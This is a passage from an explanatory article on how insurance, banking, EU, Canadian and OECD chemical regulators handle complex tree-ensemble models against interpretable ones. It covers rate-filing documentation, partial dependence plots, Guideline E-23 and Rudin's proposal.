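The plots that regulators ask for can be misleading too. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction when one input is set to the same value for every case. For the four-leaf tree, the average is 280 if all the houses are small and 400 if all are large, so the plot rises by 120 at 80 m². The tree's prediction actually rises by 160 near the station and by 80 farther out. A regulator who saw one plot for each input would miss this difference.

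In a linear model, the insurer must add each interaction deliberately, and a regulator can ask why it is there. In an ensemble, interactions arise wherever a tree splits on one input and then on another. The appendix calls for an explanation of any use of interactions, but it doesn't describe how to find them in hundreds of trees. A regulator could ask for plots of pairs of inputs, or for a comparison with a boosted model with only one split per tree.

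The NAIC warns that partial dependence plots assume the inputs are independent. It also considers correlated inputs less of a problem for trees than for linear models, because a tree splits on one input at a time. That may be right for predictions, but correlation still affects how a regulator interprets the model. When two inputs carry almost the same information, the trees may use one for some splits and the other for the rest, so each looks less important than it is.

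An insurer must also document the model in enough detail for a regulator to reproduce the rate for any possible customer. The NAIC accepts three formats: diagrams of all the trees, equivalent if-then statements, or a table with every combination of inputs and its prediction. For the boosted model with two trees, the table has four rows. The 500-tree income model from the first section could need 32,000 if-then statements. With ten inputs divided into ten ranges each, a table would need 10 billion rows. A computer can use any of these formats to check a premium, but none makes a large ensemble readable.

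Some tests are no easier to pass with a readable model. At level 3, regulators can ask whether a small change in one characteristic changes the premium a lot. The four-leaf tree values a near house of 80 m² at 160,000 euros more than one of 79 m². An ensemble with many slightly different cut-offs would usually spread this increase over several smaller steps.

The NAIC's staff write technical reports but don't approve or reject models. Each state decides whether a filing complies with its laws, and the white paper encourages states to accept predictive models that do. The association is also extending a trial programme for evaluating insurers' use of AI to cover machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

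### Rules in Europe and Canada

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as the credit and insurance models listed in the previous section. It requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the firms that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must include its accuracy, its known limitations and, where relevant, information that helps firms explain its output. A developer could meet this standard with a boosted model, a reliable attribution method and clear instructions.

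Article 13 is therefore mainly about what a developer owes its customers, such as a bank that buys a credit model. Article 11 matters more to supervisors because it requires technical documentation that lets authorities check whether the system complies with the Act. This documentation includes the algorithm's general logic and the reasons for the main design choices. As with an American rate filing, a developer may still use an ensemble but has more to document.

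Canada's financial supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Firms rate the risk of each model and match their controls to the rating. The factors they can consider include the model's complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. A complex ensemble that sets premiums would probably receive a higher rating than a short equation, and so need more thorough validation.

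International discussion has moved towards accepting some opacity in return for better performance. In a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow complex models with limited explainability if these perform better and firms manage the risks. They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and suggest that supervisors could restrict complex ones to certain types of risk or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

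### Models that predict toxicity

Chemical regulators face a similar question when a company predicts how toxic a substance is instead of testing it on animals. A typical regression model predicts the concentration that would kill half the fish in a test, based on the substance's chemical structure. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that such a model should have:

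1. a defined endpoint, meaning a clear statement of what it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of chemicals for which it is reliable
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive accuracy
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

An unambiguous algorithm doesn't have to be simple. A saved random forest always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so it can count as unambiguous if its developer discloses the trees and how the inputs are calculated. Disclosing only that the model is a random forest isn't enough, because growing the forest again with different random draws would produce different trees.

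A mechanistic interpretation links the inputs to a biological process. For example, chemicals that dissolve easily in fat also enter cell membranes more easily, which helps explain why many of them are toxic to fish. A toxicologist can check whether the coefficient for fat solubility in an equation has the expected sign. With a forest, they would need a plot or an attribution, and correlated chemical properties could make either misleading. The OECD asks for a mechanistic interpretation only "if possible" because it accepts that a model without a known mechanism can still be useful to regulators.

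The third principle is particularly relevant to tree ensembles. A forest trained on small molecules will still produce a number for a very large one, as with the 200 m² house in earlier sections, and the regulator cannot tell from that number that the training data contained no similar molecules. If the domain is stated, the regulator knows which predictions to disregard, whether or not anyone can read the model.

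### Do any of these rules forbid ensembles?

The bank guidance, the NAIC's appendix, the AI Act, E-23 and the OECD principles all leave the choice of model to the firm. The nearest thing to a ban on complex models is a paper's proposal that supervisors restrict their use for bank capital.

A firm needs more evidence for an ensemble than for a short equation. It should be able to show that a simpler model performs worse, explain how it chose the settings, and show how each important input affects the predictions, using methods whose limits it understands. It also has to save the exact version in use, since a supervisor can't reconstruct hundreds of trees from a description. An equation with ten coefficients already provides much of this evidence, but its developer must still show that the data are suitable and that the predictions remain accurate.

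The extra work an ensemble requires may lead a small insurer to choose a simpler model. If the ensemble would improve predictions only slightly, preparing plots and answering regulators' questions in every state could cost more than the improvement is worth. Large firms can spread the same cost over more customers.

### Should supervisors require interpretable models?

Rudin's 2018 paper on black boxes proposed a stricter rule that would bar firms from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This resembles the benchmarking in SR 26-2, except that American banks can choose other ways to support a model.

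The main argument for requiring readable models is that tests only cover outcomes someone has observed. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an insurer doesn't see the losses of people who rejected its price. If a model is badly wrong about these groups, the firm may never find out from its records. A person reading the model might notice an implausible rule, as Caruana's team did with asthma. Readable models would also help supervisors with few specialists, since checking 20 coefficients takes less expertise than judging whether an attribution method is suitable.

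One reason to judge models by their results is that a readable model can be wrong. The four-leaf tree undervalues the largest house near the station, and a reader could not discover this without the sales data. Testing results also gives supervisors a common standard for every type of model. Interpretability has no accepted measure, so a supervisor who required it would have to decide whether a tree with 50 leaves is still readable. A firm could meet the requirement with a short equation based on purchased scores that nobody can explain.

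Rudin's stricter rule avoids some of these problems because it applies only when accuracy is equal, but a supervisor would have to define "equal". On the benchmark in the section on accuracy, explainable boosting machines had errors about 8% higher than those of the best boosted trees. A supervisor could consider that difference negligible or a good reason to allow the ensemble, depending on the consequences of the errors and who bears them.

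What a firm must show depends largely on how quickly and completely outcomes become known. A car insurer learns about most claims within a year or two and can compare them with its predictions for every group of customers, so testing provides strong evidence. A bank that predicts mortgage losses in a severe recession may have only one such recession in its data. It can't test the model properly before the next one, so it is more important for experts to check whether each relationship in the model is plausible.

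The case for a strict requirement is strongest where outcomes are rare, delayed or missing. Rudin's reporting rule would be useful in more cases and would take little extra work, because a firm that has trained an ensemble already has the data to fit an interpretable model.
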